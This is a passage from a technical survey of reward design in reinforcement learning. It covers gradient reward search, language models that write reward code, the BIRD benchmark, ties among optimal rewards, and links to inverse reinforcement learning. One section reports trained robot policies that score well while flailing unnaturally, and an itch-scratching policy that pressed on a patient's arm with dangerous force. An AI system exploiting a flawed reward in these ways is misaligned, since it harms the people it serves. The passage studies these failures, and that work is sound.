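They tested PGRD on the bird that looks for worms in three corridors. With a separate reward entry for every situation and action, birds at every planning depth came close to the best possible score within 5,000 steps. A more compact reward, based mainly on how recently the bird had visited each place, worked faster for birds that planned three to five steps ahead, but birds with shorter plans stayed below the optimum. When the bird's model omitted the walls between corridors, learning took more than ten times as long. Birds that planned further ahead learned more slowly because they relied more on the faulty model, but all of them eventually reached the optimum. These results don't include the effort of tuning PGRD's own settings, which the team did separately for each planning depth.

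### When is the search worth its cost?

An agent that spends time improving its reward could have spent that time planning further ahead. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) therefore distinguish two claims. "Weak mitigation" means that some reward makes a limited agent do better than the designer's reward would. "Strong mitigation" means that the agent still does better when the time spent searching for that reward is counted. In the two-state task, planning one more step solves the problem, so searching for a better reward would be worthwhile only if it took less time than planning that step.

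Their design nests one search inside another. An inner agent, the actor, plans with whatever reward it receives, and an outer agent, the critic, chooses that reward to maximise the designer's reward. One version of the critic chooses from 125 candidates and keeps each one for a while before judging it, since the designer's reward may at first reflect what the actor did under the previous candidate. Another uses PGRD.

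Bratman and colleagues compared nested agents with ordinary planners that had the same processor time per decision. In a small foraging task, the nested agents did better when the time limit was below about 0.22 milliseconds. Above that, the ordinary planners did better by using the designer's reward and planning further ahead, and they were optimal at a planning depth of 11.

The nested search also improved play in Othello. With the same planning depth and number of simulated games, the nested agent took up to nearly twice as long per move as the ordinary planner. But when both had the same time per move, the nested agent won more often, even though it had to plan less. Each agent played 30,000 games per trial, so the result applies to an agent that can keep learning over a long period.

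A single fixed reward did not help in another task, in which a taxi had to collect and deliver passengers. A critic that learned which reward to give in each situation did much better than an ordinary planner when time was short. It could set one subgoal after another, such as reaching a particular square. It stopped doing well when the actor had to learn its own model of the environment, perhaps because the effect of each reward kept changing as the model improved.

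### Learning the reward alongside the policy

PGRD needs an agent that plans. Many modern agents instead adjust the parameters of a neural network, such as the network's connection weights, by policy gradient, which makes actions more likely if high returns follow them. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended gradient search to these agents. Let ω be the parameters of the policy and θ those of a learned reward, which the agent receives in addition to the designer's. Each round has two updates:

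ω′ = ω + α · (slope of the total return with respect to ω)

θ′ = θ + η · (slope of J_O(ω′) with respect to ω′) · (slope of ω′ with respect to θ)

J_O is the return under the designer's reward alone, and α and η are learning rates. The last factor measures how the learned reward affected the policy's update, and the factor before it measures whether that change in the policy increased J_O.

For example, suppose ω is the agent's tendency to switch in A and θ is the learned reward for switching. A higher θ leads to a larger ω′. If the designer values B, a larger ω′ raises the designer's return, so both slopes are positive and θ rises. If the designer valued A instead, the first slope would be negative and θ would fall.

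Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari video games. Agents with a learned reward outscored those with only the game's score in all 15, and by more than 10% in nine. The comparison favoured the learned reward, because the team tried up to 24 settings per game for it and reported the best, but kept the default settings for the other agents. The team also tested the method on five simulated robot tasks where the designer's reward arrived only every 20 steps, this time without tuning the settings for each task. The learned reward helped in four and hurt in one.

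This method adapts the reward to one agent during one period of learning. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) instead looked for a reward that would help many new agents. Each agent begins with a random policy and learns over a "lifetime" of many attempts, and only the reward carries over to the next agent. A neural network computes the reward from the agent's entire history, so the reward can, for instance, become smaller for a place that the agent has already explored.

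In one task used by Zheng and colleagues, the agent has to find an invisible goal, which stays in the same place for 200 attempts and then moves for the next agent. A good reward should make the agent first search unvisited places and then return to the goal. Calculating exactly how the reward affects an agent's lifetime would require tracing its effect through thousands of policy updates. The researchers trace only a few updates and train a second network to estimate the remaining return.

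The learned rewards worked for other kinds of agents and for environments in which actions had different effects, while copied policies did not transfer well. Booth and colleagues found that rewards often suit one learning algorithm and fail with another. The two findings may be compatible, since a reward that has to help many randomly initialised agents is less likely to be tailored to the peculiarities of one.

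### Language models that write reward code

All these methods need someone to choose the features or variables that the reward can use. A language model can choose them itself, because it can read a description of the task and write the reward function as a program. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) combined this ability with an evolutionary search. It used GPT-4 to write 16 reward functions at a time, trained a policy with each, and then asked it for improved versions of the best.

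Writing many candidates at once also guards against programming errors. For example, if each program had a 70% chance of failing to run, all 16 would fail only 0.3% of the time.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes an actual round of Eureka on a task in which a robot arm has to press a button. This version wrote eight candidates per round:

1. The language model read the task description and the environment's source code, without the reward that comes with the environment, and wrote eight reward functions.
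2. The system checked that each program worked. All eight passed.
3. It trained a separate policy with each reward for a million steps.
4. It measured how often each policy completed the task. The best succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did.
5. It kept the reward that had produced the best policy and discarded the other seven.
6. It gave the language model a summary of how each part of that reward, such as the parts for reaching and pressing the button, had changed during training. The language model used this to write a revised version.

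Ma and colleagues include the summary because a success rate alone doesn't show what to change. If the reward for reaching the button rises quickly but the reward for pressing it stays at zero, the pressing reward probably needs to be changed.

Eureka ran five rounds of 16 candidate reward functions and repeated the whole search five times, training 400 policies per task. Its rewards matched or beat those written by researchers on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks. The training settings favoured the researchers' rewards because the benchmark's creators had tuned them for those rewards. But Eureka could select its rewards by the same measure used in the final comparison.

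### Spending training time more carefully

Eureka trains every candidate for the full time, even if early results look hopeless. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the training into short blocks and decides after each block which candidate to train next. This choice is hard because a reward can produce quick progress and then stall, while a better one starts slowly. A system that always continues with the current leader may miss the better reward, and one that keeps switching may not train any policy for long enough.

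Zhang and colleagues compared several rules for making this choice. The rule that did best on average estimates how far each candidate has fallen short and gives more training to those that could still be the best. With a budget equal to 15 full training runs, their system achieved 56% more task reward than training every candidate to the end. In some tasks it matched the researchers' rewards with as little as one-eighth of the computation.

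Eureka also discards everything except the current best reward, although a weaker one might lead to something better after a few changes. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep all the candidates in a tree, in which each reward is a revision of the one above it. To decide which branch to extend, the system gives each candidate a priority:

priority = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value) + λ · ( √( 2 log(N_parent + 1) / N ) + rating )

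The value reflects the best results found on that branch. N is the number of visits to the candidate, and N_parent is the number of visits to its parent. The rating is the language model's estimate of how promising the reward is. The weight λ shrinks during the search, so the system explores at first and later concentrates on the best branches.

For example, let λ = 0.5 and ignore the rating. Suppose one branch has a scaled value of 0.8 after eight visits, another has 0.5 after one visit, and their parent has nine visits. The two branches' priorities are about 1.18 and 1.57, so the system tries the second branch again despite its lower value. It then prompts the language model to revise the reward in a particular way, such as by adding a new part, adjusting the weights or combining it with a successful reward from elsewhere in the tree.

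Gao and colleagues compared the methods on seven robot tasks, with 80 candidates each. Scores were scaled so that the researchers' own rewards get 1. With a small language model, their method scored 1.70 and Eureka 0.63. With a larger one, the scores were 2.68 and 2.00, so better search helped more when the weaker model wrote the rewards. They acknowledge that their method does not reduce the need for repeated training.

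### Searching without a score

All the searches described so far need a person to define a measure of success. *RDA* (2026) replaces that measure with ratings from a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. The model splits an instruction, such as walking to a package and pushing it with both hands, into subtasks and writes a reward with a separate part for each. After training, the model uses images of the resulting behaviour to rate how well the policy completed the task, then revises the reward accordingly.

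In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) have a language model write programs that measure success from recorded data. Three such programs vote on the best candidate reward function. In five robot tasks, the reward functions found were on average worse than the ones supplied with the environments, and so were Eureka's. The best of ten searches beat the supplied reward in three tasks. But Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best of the ten with measures they had written themselves, so a user without such measures would not know which reward to pick.

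### Comparing the methods

Published results are hard to compare, because each team uses different tasks, language models and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs the methods with shared code and the same language model. It tested six of them:

| Method | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| Eureka | Keeps only the best reward |
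| REvolve | Evolves several separate populations of rewards |
| R* | Swaps parts between rewards and refits their weights |
| RF-Agent | Searches a tree |
| CARD | Writes one reward per round and rejects it without training if it ranks past failures above successes |
| RDA | Judges images instead of using a score |

The comparison covered 21 simulated robot tasks. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four. REvolve did best overall, although RDA beat it on the humanoid tasks. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest. Tree search did not show the clear advantage over Eureka that Gao and colleagues had reported. Differences between the studies in tasks, budget and language model could all have contributed, and BIRD did not test how much its results depend on the language model.

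Later rounds of search brought smaller and smaller improvements, probably because the language model mostly adjusted the weights of existing parts of the reward. The rewards also did not become more like the reference reward supplied with each environment. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that their EPIC distance from the reference rose slightly over five rounds on the robot-arm tasks for all four methods it examined. This distance also barely predicted how well the trained policy would do.

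The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA or CARD. Only four clearly helped:

- judging a policy at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of at the end;
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
- using task success to rank candidates;
- showing the language model the previous four turns of its work.

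Most of the other choices had small or uncertain effects, including many that the researchers had proposed themselves.

Two new methods, ERA-U and ERA-S, are modified versions of RDA. ERA-U came from a search through 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks, which stopped when one beat RDA by 0.21 on a success scale from 0 to 1. It adds five simple choices to RDA. For example, the language model describes its design before writing the code, and a new reward replaces the current one only if it does better. ERA-S is identical to ERA-U except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's own measure instead of the vision-language model's judgement.

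ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second across the 21 tasks, and they still did when the researchers excluded the tasks used for development. ERA-U had no access to the benchmark's measure, yet it beat every method that did except ERA-S. But it is unclear how much each addition contributed. Of the five additions, only the choice of when to judge the policy was among the four that had clearly helped on their own, and the researchers added it in the same step as they increased the amount of training.

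### What people thought of the results

A search improves whatever its score measures, which may not be what the designer wants. To check for this mismatch, two BIRD researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method produced each. They rated how fully the policy completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked.

The clips included 67 policies for making a humanoid walk or crawl. Nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward's success threshold, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. The researchers then wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards. The problem was therefore in the reference reward itself, not only in how the policies had learned. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch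 but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

There were only two raters, and both knew the purpose of the study. They agreed fairly well about completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less well about naturalness (0.54). The finding about the humanoids is more secure than these figures suggest, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for walking and crawling were the lowest possible. The ratings for robot arms are much less certain, because people have weaker expectations about what natural movement looks like for them.

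Replacing the score with a model's judgement may not solve the problem. Human raters' completion scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's on the simpler robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 for robots that assist patients, where success can depend on forces that a video does not show. A vision-language model has the same difficulty. For the policies with the highest benchmark scores, its ratings differed from the benchmark by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Some of this gap may reflect flaws in the benchmark, since a judge should give a low rating to a humanoid that hops backwards, even if its benchmark score is high. But if the model's judgement is less accurate than the benchmark, a search that relies on it loses reliable guidance once its policies become good.

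## Does a search over rewards have a unique answer?

A search over rewards may not have a unique answer, because many rewards may reach the highest score. The score J(R) depends only on the behaviour that R produces, so two rewards tie whenever they make the agent behave in the same way. Which rewards tie therefore depends on the agent.

### Ties for the best reward

The short-sighted agent in the two-state task considers only the next reward. Starting from A, it scores 4.5 when it acts on the designer's own reward and 9 when it acts on the earlier shaped reward. The shaped reward gives 0 for staying in A, 4.5 for switching to B, 0.5 for staying in B and −4 for leaving B. The difference between the two rewards helps the short-sighted agent, but an observer cannot detect it by watching a full planner, which has no depth limit.

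Many other rewards would help it just as much. The short-sighted agent scores 9 whenever

R(A, switch) > R(A, stay) and R(B, stay) > R(B, switch)

If someone drew all four rewards independently from the same range, about one draw in four would meet both conditions. A full planner has different conditions. If it moves to B and stays there, its values are V(B) = 10 R(B, stay) and V(A) = R(A, switch) + 9 R(B, stay). Any single departure from this plan must lower its return, which requires

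R(A, stay) < 0.1 R(A, switch) + 0.9 R(B, stay)

R(B, switch) < 1.9 R(B, stay) − 0.9 R(A, switch)

The true reward meets these two conditions but fails the first two, while the shaped reward meets all four.

Both agents always take the action they rate highest. If an agent follows a softmax policy instead, there may be exactly one best reward function, or none. Suppose the short-sighted agent follows a softmax policy with β = 1 and chooses B with probability p from either state, so that its expected score from A is 9p. In each state, increasing the gap between the reward for choosing B and the reward for the other action always raises p. The score is 8.90 with a gap of 4.5 and 8.999 with a gap of 9, but no reward function achieves a score of 9, so none is best. If the designer limits rewards to between −1 and 1, the only best reward function gives 1 for choosing B in each state and −1 for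 the other action, and it scores about 7.9.

Sorg and colleagues imposed this limit when they tested PGRD, their gradient method, with β = 100. At that setting, a short-sighted agent would take the better of two actions more than 99.99% of the time even if the gap between them were only 0.1, so many rewards would be practically tied.

Larger searches also seem to find multiple rewards that score almost equally well. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a reward's EPIC distance from the reference reward barely predicted its score overall, although the correlation ranged from −0.4 to 0.4 on individual tasks.

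### Choosing among tied rewards

A designer can use other criteria to choose among tied rewards. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) proposes three criteria for a new reward: its optimal policies should also be optimal for the original task, it should speed up learning, and people should be able to understand it.

To judge whether a reward will speed up learning, Devidze measures how far the right action leads the others when the agent looks only a certain number of steps ahead. For the immediate reward in the two-state task, the lead is 0 under the true reward and 4.5 under the shaped one. A general way to create such a lead is to use the optimal state values as the potential:

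R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), summing over next states s′

This reward is 0 for every optimal action and negative for every other action, so even an agent that considers only the immediate reward behaves optimally. In the two-state task, the reward is 0 for switching in A and staying in B, and −0.9 for the other two actions.

The designer must already know the optimal values to write this reward. The reward also attaches numbers to most states, which makes it hard for people to read. Devidze therefore limits how many states can carry a reward and searches for the most helpful reward within that limit. A later version of the method changes the reward during training, because the reward that helps a learner most depends on what the learner currently does. So even one agent may have no single best reward for its whole training.

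Another option is to prefer the reward closest to the designer's own. Suppose the designer wants the short-sighted agent's reward for the right action to exceed its reward for the other action by 0.1 in each state. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squared differences, raises the reward for the right action by 0.05 and lowers the other by 0.05. This gives a unique answer, with rewards of −0.05 for staying and 0.05 for switching in A, and 1.05 for staying and 0.95 for switching in B.

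Finding the closest reward is much harder in general. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) consider an agent that may adopt any nearly optimal policy. The reward must ensure that all such policies avoid certain actions. They prove that finding even an approximately closest reward is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. The number of acceptable policies can grow exponentially with the size of the task, and each might call for a different change to the reward. The problem is easier if the designer wants one particular policy.

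### Giving the same reward to a better planner

Some of the rewards that tie for the short-sighted agent are bad for an agent that plans further ahead. Consider this one:

| State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | stay | −1 |
| A | switch | 0 |
| B | stay | −10 |
| B | switch | −11 |

In A, the short-sighted agent prefers moving, which earns 0, to staying, which earns −1. In B, it prefers staying, which earns −10, to moving, which earns −11. So it moves to B and stays there, and its true return, by the designer's standard, is 9. A full planner compares the total reward of whole plans, which is −10 for staying in A forever, −90 for moving to B and staying there, and about −52 for going back and forth. So it stays in A, and its true return is 0.

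Looking one step further is enough to cause the failure. Over two steps, staying in A and then switching gives −1, while switching and then staying in B gives −9. The agent therefore stays, planning to switch on the next step, but then it faces the same choice and stays again.

A designer who tests only the short-sighted agent cannot distinguish this reward from the shaped one, because both score 9. If the designer later installs a better planner, the shaped reward will still work but the other will fail completely, so the designer has to test or search again after an upgrade. A designer who expects an upgrade could test each candidate reward with both agents from the start, if a version of the better planner is available.

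More capable agents can also make the choice of reward less important. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used a fairly weak learning algorithm on its robot-arm tasks, because a stronger one solves several of them under almost any reasonable reward. The reward in the table is not reasonable, because it heavily penalises the agent for being where the designer wants it. Better agents may need less guidance from a reward that roughly describes the task, but they may also be better at maximising a wrong reward.

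*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows a related risk for rewards learned from data, which can have a low error on that data and still produce a policy that does badly. This happens mainly because optimisation changes which situations the agent meets, so the agent may rely on the reward where it is inaccurate. A low enough error does guarantee a good policy.

### Any behaviour from any model

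With a suitable reward, a planner can produce any behaviour, even if its model of the environment is wrong. Sorg and colleagues' formula for such a reward, introduced with PGRD, starts from any chosen scores C for the actions and the agent's model T:

R(s, a) = C(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max over b of C(s′, b), summing over next states s′

The proof that the agent's planned values Q then equal C has two steps:

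1. A full planner finds values that satisfy Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max over b of Q(s′, b). Put the reward into this equation and replace Q with C. The two sums cancel and leave C(s, a) on both sides, so C is a solution.
2. There is no other solution. Suppose two solutions differed by at most D. Taking maxima and averages cannot increase the difference, and the equation then multiplies it by γ, so they could differ by at most γD. Since γ is less than 1, D must be 0.

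For example, if C is the true action values in the two-state task, the formula gives a different reward for each agent. The last row uses the scores themselves, because an agent that considers only the next reward does not use its model.

| Agent | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner, correct model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full planner, believes the actions have swapped effects | −0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
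| Considers only the next reward | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 9.1 |

Each action gets the same score from all three agents, so they behave identically, even under a softmax policy. The first row is the designer's reward. Each of the other rows combines the designer's goal with a correction for the way the agent plans, and the two cannot be told apart from the numbers alone. Someone who did not know about the agents would have little reason to think that the three rewards serve the same goal.

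Other scores would send the agent to A or keep it moving back and forth. An agent that plans to maximise a reward could therefore behave in any way, unless something restricts the reward or the model.

The proof also shows that ties are unavoidable for an agent of this kind. Adding a constant to all of a state's scores does not change which action the agent prefers there. The corresponding change to the reward is potential shaping, computed with the agent's model instead of the true transition probabilities. An agent with a wrong model therefore has different ties from an agent with a correct one.

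The theorem needs separate reward entries, which are impractical in large tasks and can produce only behaviour that depends on the agent's current observation. Sorg and colleagues tested a version of the worm-eating task in which the bird could see the worm only on reaching it. Rewards with one entry per observation and action did poorly, so the team used the more compact reward based on recent visits.

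### Tasks that no reward can express

A reward function usually depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A designer may accept several different policies, and Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward function of this kind makes exactly those policies optimal.

Suppose a designer wants the agent in the two-state task to settle in one state, but does not mind which. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, it has four possible policies, and only "always switch" is unacceptable. If the other three were all optimal from either starting state, both actions would be optimal in each state, because some of these policies stay there and others switch. "Always switch" would then be optimal too, because it would consist entirely of optimal actions.

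The designer can succeed by requiring only that every acceptable policy have a higher return than every unacceptable one, even if some acceptable policies are not optimal. With a reward of −1 for each switch, every acceptable policy has a return of 0 or −1, while the unacceptable policy of always switching has a return of −10. Abel and colleagues use a similar example to distinguish this requirement from the stricter one that all acceptable policies be optimal. They also describe a task that sounds simple but has no suitable reward, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction and may choose any of the four.

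Such cases are common in small tasks. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition they tried, they found sets that no reward could express. These sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It uses a linear programme to look for a reward that gives all the acceptable policies the same return and a lower return to every other policy that differs from one of them in a single action. The environment must be known, because a set of policies may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

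A search only has to find a reward that produces one good behaviour, so it can succeed despite these limits. They matter more to a designer who wants the reward to specify every acceptable behaviour.

### Rewards fitted to one learning algorithm

Two learning algorithms can differ in ways that are much harder to predict than differences in planning depth or model errors. When Booth and colleagues changed only the discount factor or learning rate of a Q-learning agent in Hungry-Thirsty, the rankings of the same rewards before and after the change had a correlation between 0.04 and 0.12, on a scale from −1 to 1. When they compared pairs of different algorithms on 107 rewards written by experts, the correlation was between −0.08 and 0.25. The best reward usually changed too, although two of the algorithms, PPO and A2C, both did best with the designer's own objective.

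In the most extreme case, a reward kept an agent trained with the DDQN algorithm free of hunger for an average of 46 of the 200 steps in an episode, but kept one trained with A2C free of hunger for almost none. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 28 and 3. The gap was still large, but smaller than before, probably because Booth and colleagues had chosen this reward for its unusually large difference.

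Their conclusion that 68% of experts overfitted rests on less direct evidence. They counted an expert's final reward as overfitted if another reward the expert had tried did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. But they did not run the rewards with each expert's own algorithm and settings, so some of these experts may simply have picked a weaker reward.

The experts' comments suggest another reason why their rewards failed. Most of the experts (83%) chose numbers by judging how good each state was, as though the agent would maximise only its immediate reward. One expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative rewards for the two thirsty states. An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards does best by drinking for ever. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once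 as a setting of the learning algorithm.

Later work supports the idea that rewards and algorithm settings depend on each other. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft. They paired one algorithm setting with one reward weight at a time, tried 100 values of each, and trained every combination ten times. The two choices affected each other, more strongly in some pairs than in others. They then tuned rewards and settings together in four environments. This did significantly better than the baseline in half of them and about as well in the others, with little extra computation.

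Some evidence also suggests that a good reward can transfer between algorithms. *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a language model to write extra rewards and extra state descriptions for the algorithm TD3. They also improved the results of PPO and another algorithm, SAC, without a new search. The experiment transferred the rewards and descriptions together, so it does not show how much the rewards contributed. Its results are compatible with those of Booth and colleagues, because a reward can help a second algorithm without being the best one for it.

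## How are inference and search related mathematically?

The best reward depends on the agent that will use it, and an inferred reward depends on how the observer thinks the demonstrator chooses. Both problems therefore have two levels. Let π_R be the policy that results from reward R, and let S be a score for policies:

choose R in ℛ to maximise S(π_R)

The inner level turns a reward R into a policy π_R, and the outer level adjusts R. In IRL, S measures how well π_R fits the observed behaviour, for example by the probability π_R gives to the demonstrator's actions. In reward search, S is π_R's expected score on the designer's objective. If an agent is still learning, π_R stands for everything it does over its lifetime.

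Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, write both problems in this form and give one algorithm for the whole class. Their inner level always produces an optimal policy. Taken literally, this would make reward search useless, because only bounded agents can benefit from a separate reward.

Other choices of S give related problems:

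- Qian, Weng and Tan (2023), in *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let S be a measure that is not a sum of rewards, such as the Sharpe ratio, which compares an investment's returns with its risk.
- *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies on one set of environments and uses a separate validation score as S, so that the search favours rewards whose policies generalise.
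- *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) includes learning from human feedback. The inner level optimises a policy for a reward model, and the outer level adjusts the model until it predicts people's preferences.

### A hypothesis or an actual agent

In IRL, the inner level is the behavioural model f, a hypothesis about a demonstrator whose internal workings the observer usually cannot examine. In search, the inner level is G(R), the agent that the designer will use. A designer can run that agent and measure the result without understanding how it works, but an observer has to state the hypothesis explicitly.

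Inference and search differ in how they handle ties between optimal policies. Zeng and colleagues point out that a reward can have several optimal policies, so the two-level problem is not well defined until a rule selects one. Their rule selects the most random one, which is also the policy that an agent with a bonus for randomness approaches as the bonus shrinks to zero. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state task always leaves A and stays in B. A reward of 0 everywhere would fit perfectly if the observer could choose freely among its optimal policies. Under the rule of Zeng and colleagues, it fits badly, because the selected policy leaves or stays with equal probability in each state. The observer has to assume a rule like this, whereas a designer can run the agent and see how it breaks ties.

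| | Inverse reinforcement learning | Reward search |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Demonstrations, a behavioural model and usually the transition probabilities | The designer's objective, an agent and an environment to run it in |
| Inner level | A hypothesis about the demonstrator | The agent that will use the reward |
| Correct answer | The reward the demonstrator actually has | Any reward with the highest score |
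| Why several rewards may fit | They predict the same behaviour | They lead the agent to equally good behaviour |
| Typical failure | The observer mistakes a bias or false belief for a preference | The reward stops working when the agent or environment changes |

In inference, a reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still be wrong, because it may differ from the demonstrator's actual reward. In search, the score defines the right answer, so all rewards tied for the top score are equally good as long as the agent and environment stay the same.

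### The shared gradient

Suppose the reward has adjustable parameters θ. By the chain rule, the effect of θ on the score has two factors:

slope of S with respect to θ = (slope of S with respect to π) × (slope of π with respect to θ)

The first factor depends on whether the problem is inference or search. The second depends only on how the inner level turns rewards into actions, so the same calculation works for both problems.

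The second factor is usually zero for an optimal policy, which makes it useless. Suppose each step in B gives a reward of θ and each step in A gives 0. An optimal agent goes to B whenever θ is positive, so a small change in θ usually has no effect on its behaviour. Under a softmax policy, the probability of going to B changes smoothly with θ.

Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, derived the second factor for IRL. They proved that the slope of an action value is the action value obtained by keeping the optimal policy fixed and replacing the reward with its slope. In this example, the slope of the reward is 1 in B and 0 in A, which is the original reward of the two-state task. The slopes of the four action values are therefore the action values of that task, 8.1 and 9 in A, and 10 and 9.1 in B.

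With β = 1 and θ = 1, the agent switches in A with probability 0.711. The average slope of its action values there is 0.711 × 9 + 0.289 × 8.1 = 8.74, so the slope of that probability is:

0.711 × (9 − 8.74) = 0.185

The result is the same for staying in B, so raising θ by 0.1 makes the agent about 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose B from either state.

Let p be the probability of choosing B. Suppose an observer wants to fit a demonstrator who chooses B 86% of the time, and a designer wants the agent to spend its time in B.

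| Problem | Score S | Slope of S with respect to p | Slope of S with respect to θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | −(p − 0.86)² | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.185 = 0.06 |
| Search | 9p | 9 | 9 × 0.185 = 1.7 |

Both slopes are positive, so both the observer and the designer raise θ. The observer stops at θ = 2, where the model chooses B 86% of the time and reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, including the mistakes. The designer wants fewer mistakes, and a higher θ always reduces them, so the search continues until θ reaches the designer's limit.

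When Sorg and colleagues developed PGRD in 2010, they took the second factor from Neu and Szepesvári and estimated the first from the designer's rewards, as ordinary policy gradient methods do. They also adapted the calculation to agents with a limited planning depth. If the agent does no planning, its reward directly scores its actions, so adjusting the reward adjusts the policy and PGRD becomes a standard policy gradient method.

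Many rewards produce the same policy, which can slow down gradient methods because the size of a change in θ may be a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. Neu and Szepesvári therefore used natural gradients, which measure the size of a step by how much it changes the policy. They tested this in 10-by-10 gridworlds where the observer knew the reward's features only roughly. The average error, measured as distance from the demonstrator's policy, was 0.016 with natural gradients, 0.138 with ordinary gradients and 0.247 with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. When the features were exact, ordinary gradients did best. Measuring error this way favoured the gradient methods, since Abbeel and Ng's algorithm aims to match the demonstrator's return.

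### The cost of the inner level

Every change to the reward requires a new policy, so the inner level usually takes most of the computation. Kang explains that the computation in Rust's method grows quickly with the number of state variables. If the observer divides each of three variables into 100 values, there are a million states, and adding a fourth variable raises the number to 100 million.

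Researchers have found several ways to avoid solving the inner problem completely each time. Su and Judd's 2012 method, as Kang describes it, solves for the reward parameters and the state values together, with the Bellman equation as a constraint. Zeng and colleagues update the reward and the policy in a single loop. They add a bonus for randomness so that the policy responds smoothly to changes in the reward, then gradually reduce it because a fixed bonus can lead to a poor solution of the original problem. Reducing the bonus makes their guarantee much weaker, since halving the permitted error then multiplies the bound on the number of samples by about 1,000, compared with 8 if the bonus stays fixed.

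Adversarial methods such as GAIL also take only small policy steps between changes to the reward, so the final reward never has to train an agent from scratch. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found that such rewards trained new agents poorly on simulated robots, in the same environments as the demonstrations. One robot ended up with a negative return, and the others stopped improving well short of the demonstrator's level.

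### Searching for a reward that imitates

A designer can also search for a reward by scoring each candidate on how closely the resulting learner's behaviour matches a demonstrator's. If the learner chooses actions the way the demonstrator does, no reward scores higher than the demonstrator's own, but this may not hold if the learner chooses differently.

Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state task is a full planner with the true reward and β = 1, so it chooses B 71% of the time. The learner also has β = 1 but considers only the next reward. The table gives the probability that each would choose B under three reward functions, each written as its values for A stay, A switch, B stay and B switch, in that order.

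| Reward | Full planner | Short-sighted learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (true reward) | 71% | 50% |
| 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 71% | 71% |
| 0, 0.9, −9.1, −10 | 0.03% | 71% |

An observer who models the demonstrator correctly would accept the first two rewards, while a designer who wants the learner to imitate the demonstrator would accept the last two. The second reward solves both problems because it is a shaped version of the true reward, with a potential of 0 in A and 1 in B.

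*EvIL* first infers a reward and then searches for a potential that speeds up training on it. Sapora and colleagues infer the reward from 100 demonstrations, using several discriminators and occasionally restarting the policy so that the reward can be used to train new agents. An evolutionary algorithm then tries 64 potentials per generation for 300 generations. It scores each potential by how quickly it raises an agent's return under the inferred reward, since the true reward is unknown.

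The added shaping improved training on all four robots. In tests on three of them, it also helped when the new agent's limbs had different lengths. Using the demonstrator's estimated state values as the potential, which looks ideal in theory, hindered training on three of the four robots. Sapora and colleagues suspect that these estimates are accurate only in states that a skilled agent visits, while a beginner needs guidance in other states. The search involves 19,200 training runs, most of them shortened, so it makes sense mainly when a designer can train in a simulator that needs little compute and wants to save time on a real robot.

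### Reward programs that explain demonstrations

The language-model searches described earlier, such as Eureka, keep a reward program if training on it produces a successful policy. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for a program that explains demonstrations. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) traces the idea of learning readable reward programs from examples to earlier work, including a 2022 paper by Zhou and Li.

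GRACE searches in a loop:

1. A language model looks at some demonstrations and writes several Python functions, each of which gives a number to any state.
2. The system scores each function r by

   fitness(r) = average of log D over the demonstrator's states + average of log(1 − D) over other states

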